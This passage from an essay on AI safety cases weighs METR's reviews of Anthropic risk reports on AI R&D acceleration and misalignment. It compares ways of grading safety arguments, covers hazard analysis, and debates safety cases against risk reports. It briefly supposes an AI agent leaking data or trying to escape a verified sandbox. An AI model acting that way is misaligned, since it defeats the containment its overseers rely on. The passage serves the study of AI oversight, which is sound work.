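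METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that research was moving 1.97 times as fast. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a detailed reply.

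Because 1.97 is so close to 2, describing it as "less than two" can make an open question sound settled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's estimate for October was also about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. If the August figure of 1.97 was equally uncertain, the chance that the true figure exceeded two was about 48%. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but not to a level that most people would ignore.

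The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and it listed the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Readers who accept METR's estimate are therefore trusting its judgement rather than an argument they can inspect.

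Reviewers have had different levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

### Confidence in a claim and confidence in its argument

METR was confident in Anthropic's February conclusion but not in the argument for it. People often have good reasons to believe a claim that someone else has argued for badly, because they can draw on everything they know, while the argument's strength depends only on the evidence and reasoning it contains.

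In the Baconian method, a grade belongs to an argument, so an assessor would need two grades to record this difference. METR's main doubts about the February report could be listed as follows:

- the lowest survey answer could conceal a high probability;
- the wording could have influenced the answers;
- employees might be unable to judge the model's abilities;
- other fields might be automated before AI research;
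- research could speed up dangerously without full automation.

The report's own argument scores 0|5, meaning it resolves none of the five doubts. If the assessor thinks METR's tests and the public record resolve the first four, the wider argument scores 4|5.

A Bayesian would calculate one probability from the report's evidence and another from all the evidence. Suppose a reviewer starts with 80% confidence that the risk is very low. If the report's survey has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and the evidence from outside the report has a ratio of 20, confidence rises to 83% after the survey and 99% after both. Without the survey, it would still reach 98.8%. A reader who sees only the 99% might think the survey accounted for much of the increase.

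Under Assurance 2.0, the reviewer would attach an undercutting defeater to the inference METR was uncertain about, from "the model can't automate research" to "the risk is low". The top-level claim would then be unsupported, even if the reviewer believed it. Anthropic could repair the case by adding the outside evidence and explaining why it also covers partial automation. Assurance 2.0 is stricter than METR's approach, in which a reviewer can record that an argument is weak and still agree with its conclusion.

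The decision determines which kind of confidence matters more. A company deciding whether to withdraw Opus 4.6 should use everything it knows about the model. A company asking whether a similar survey could justify releasing a more capable successor should look at how much confidence the survey's argument supported, because the good record of Opus 4.6 is little evidence about the successor.

A partial proof can easily get credit for confidence that comes from elsewhere. Suppose an agent has run in a verified sandbox for a year without leaking data. A board may be confident that it won't leak data next month, but much of that confidence may come from the agent never having tried. Reviewers can check by asking how confident they would be without the proof. If they would be almost as confident, the proof adds little to the case for this agent, though it might add more for one that does try to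 escape.

### Hazards and the whole life of a system

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, safety researchers at the University of York, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most safety cases for frontier AI justify deployment only after the developers have built the system. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. By contrast, they say, AI developers mostly argue that a model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong.

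Developers would begin with a hazard analysis, which identifies what could cause harm, how likely it is and how severe the harm would be. They would then try to eliminate each hazard, reduce any they can't eliminate, and record who has accepted the remaining risk. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, they could filter its training data, train it to refuse dangerous requests and add further safeguards after release. The safety case would explain all these decisions and stay in use until the company retired the model.

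Supporters of safety cases for AI often point to their use in nuclear power and aviation. The York researchers reply that this record is irrelevant if AI developers borrow the name but not the methods. This is a good argument, but there is little empirical evidence that the methods work even in those industries, as Buhl and colleagues concede. The York researchers also acknowledge that it is unclear which hazards developers should list for a frontier model, and their example covers only two.

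The review of DeepMind's case supports part of their criticism. Barrett and colleagues found three informal threat models but no record of hazards with their causes and severity, no targets for reducing risk and no argument that the list was complete. The criticism is less fair to Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which includes claims about how the company trained its models, a review before internal deployment and monitoring during use.

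Hazard analysis would also help reviewers estimate how much of the danger a partial proof covers. Without a list of the ways the system could cause harm, they could know exactly what an engineer had proved about a sandbox and still have no basis for saying how much safer the proven property made the system.

### Whether safety cases help at all

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will bias their thinking. Greenblatt thinks the bias would be worse because the company probably wouldn't stop if they failed to make a good case. Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports that collect the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff. Independent experts would review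 each report and say whether any redactions had removed important evidence.

Greenblatt discusses the objection that this shifts the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, it can seem acceptable for a company to continue because nobody has found compelling evidence of danger, even though its inability to show that its model is safe would otherwise seem like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but expects them to respond by writing bad safety cases, and doubts that pointing out the flaws would lead to strong action. A risk report could still include a safety case for others to criticise.

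The York researchers think this is an objection to safety cases done badly, since a good one should include evidence about risk collected throughout development. A team that has worked on misalignment safety cases for more than two years reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that writing one for a real deployment dramatically changed its priorities. Earlier exercises about hypothetical models had not made the team work out which security measures and evidence actually existed. This is one team's view of its own work, but it suggests that writing a case can lead people to look for problems as well as excuses.

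The bias that worries Greenblatt can also affect a risk report, so a document's title matters less than who writes it and what reviewers can see. Anthropic's risk report included a survey of 16 employees, and METR found wording that could have led people to understate the model's abilities. Greenblatt's ideal report would instead have independent authors with access to everything important.

The effect also depends on what happens when a case fails. A reader of Greenblatt's essay replied that safety cases would look quite different if someone evaluated them and could stop research whose safety was in doubt. METR and DeepMind's reviewers lacked that power. With it, they could have refused a case until the developer supplied the missing evidence, and METR would not have had to rely on what happened after release.
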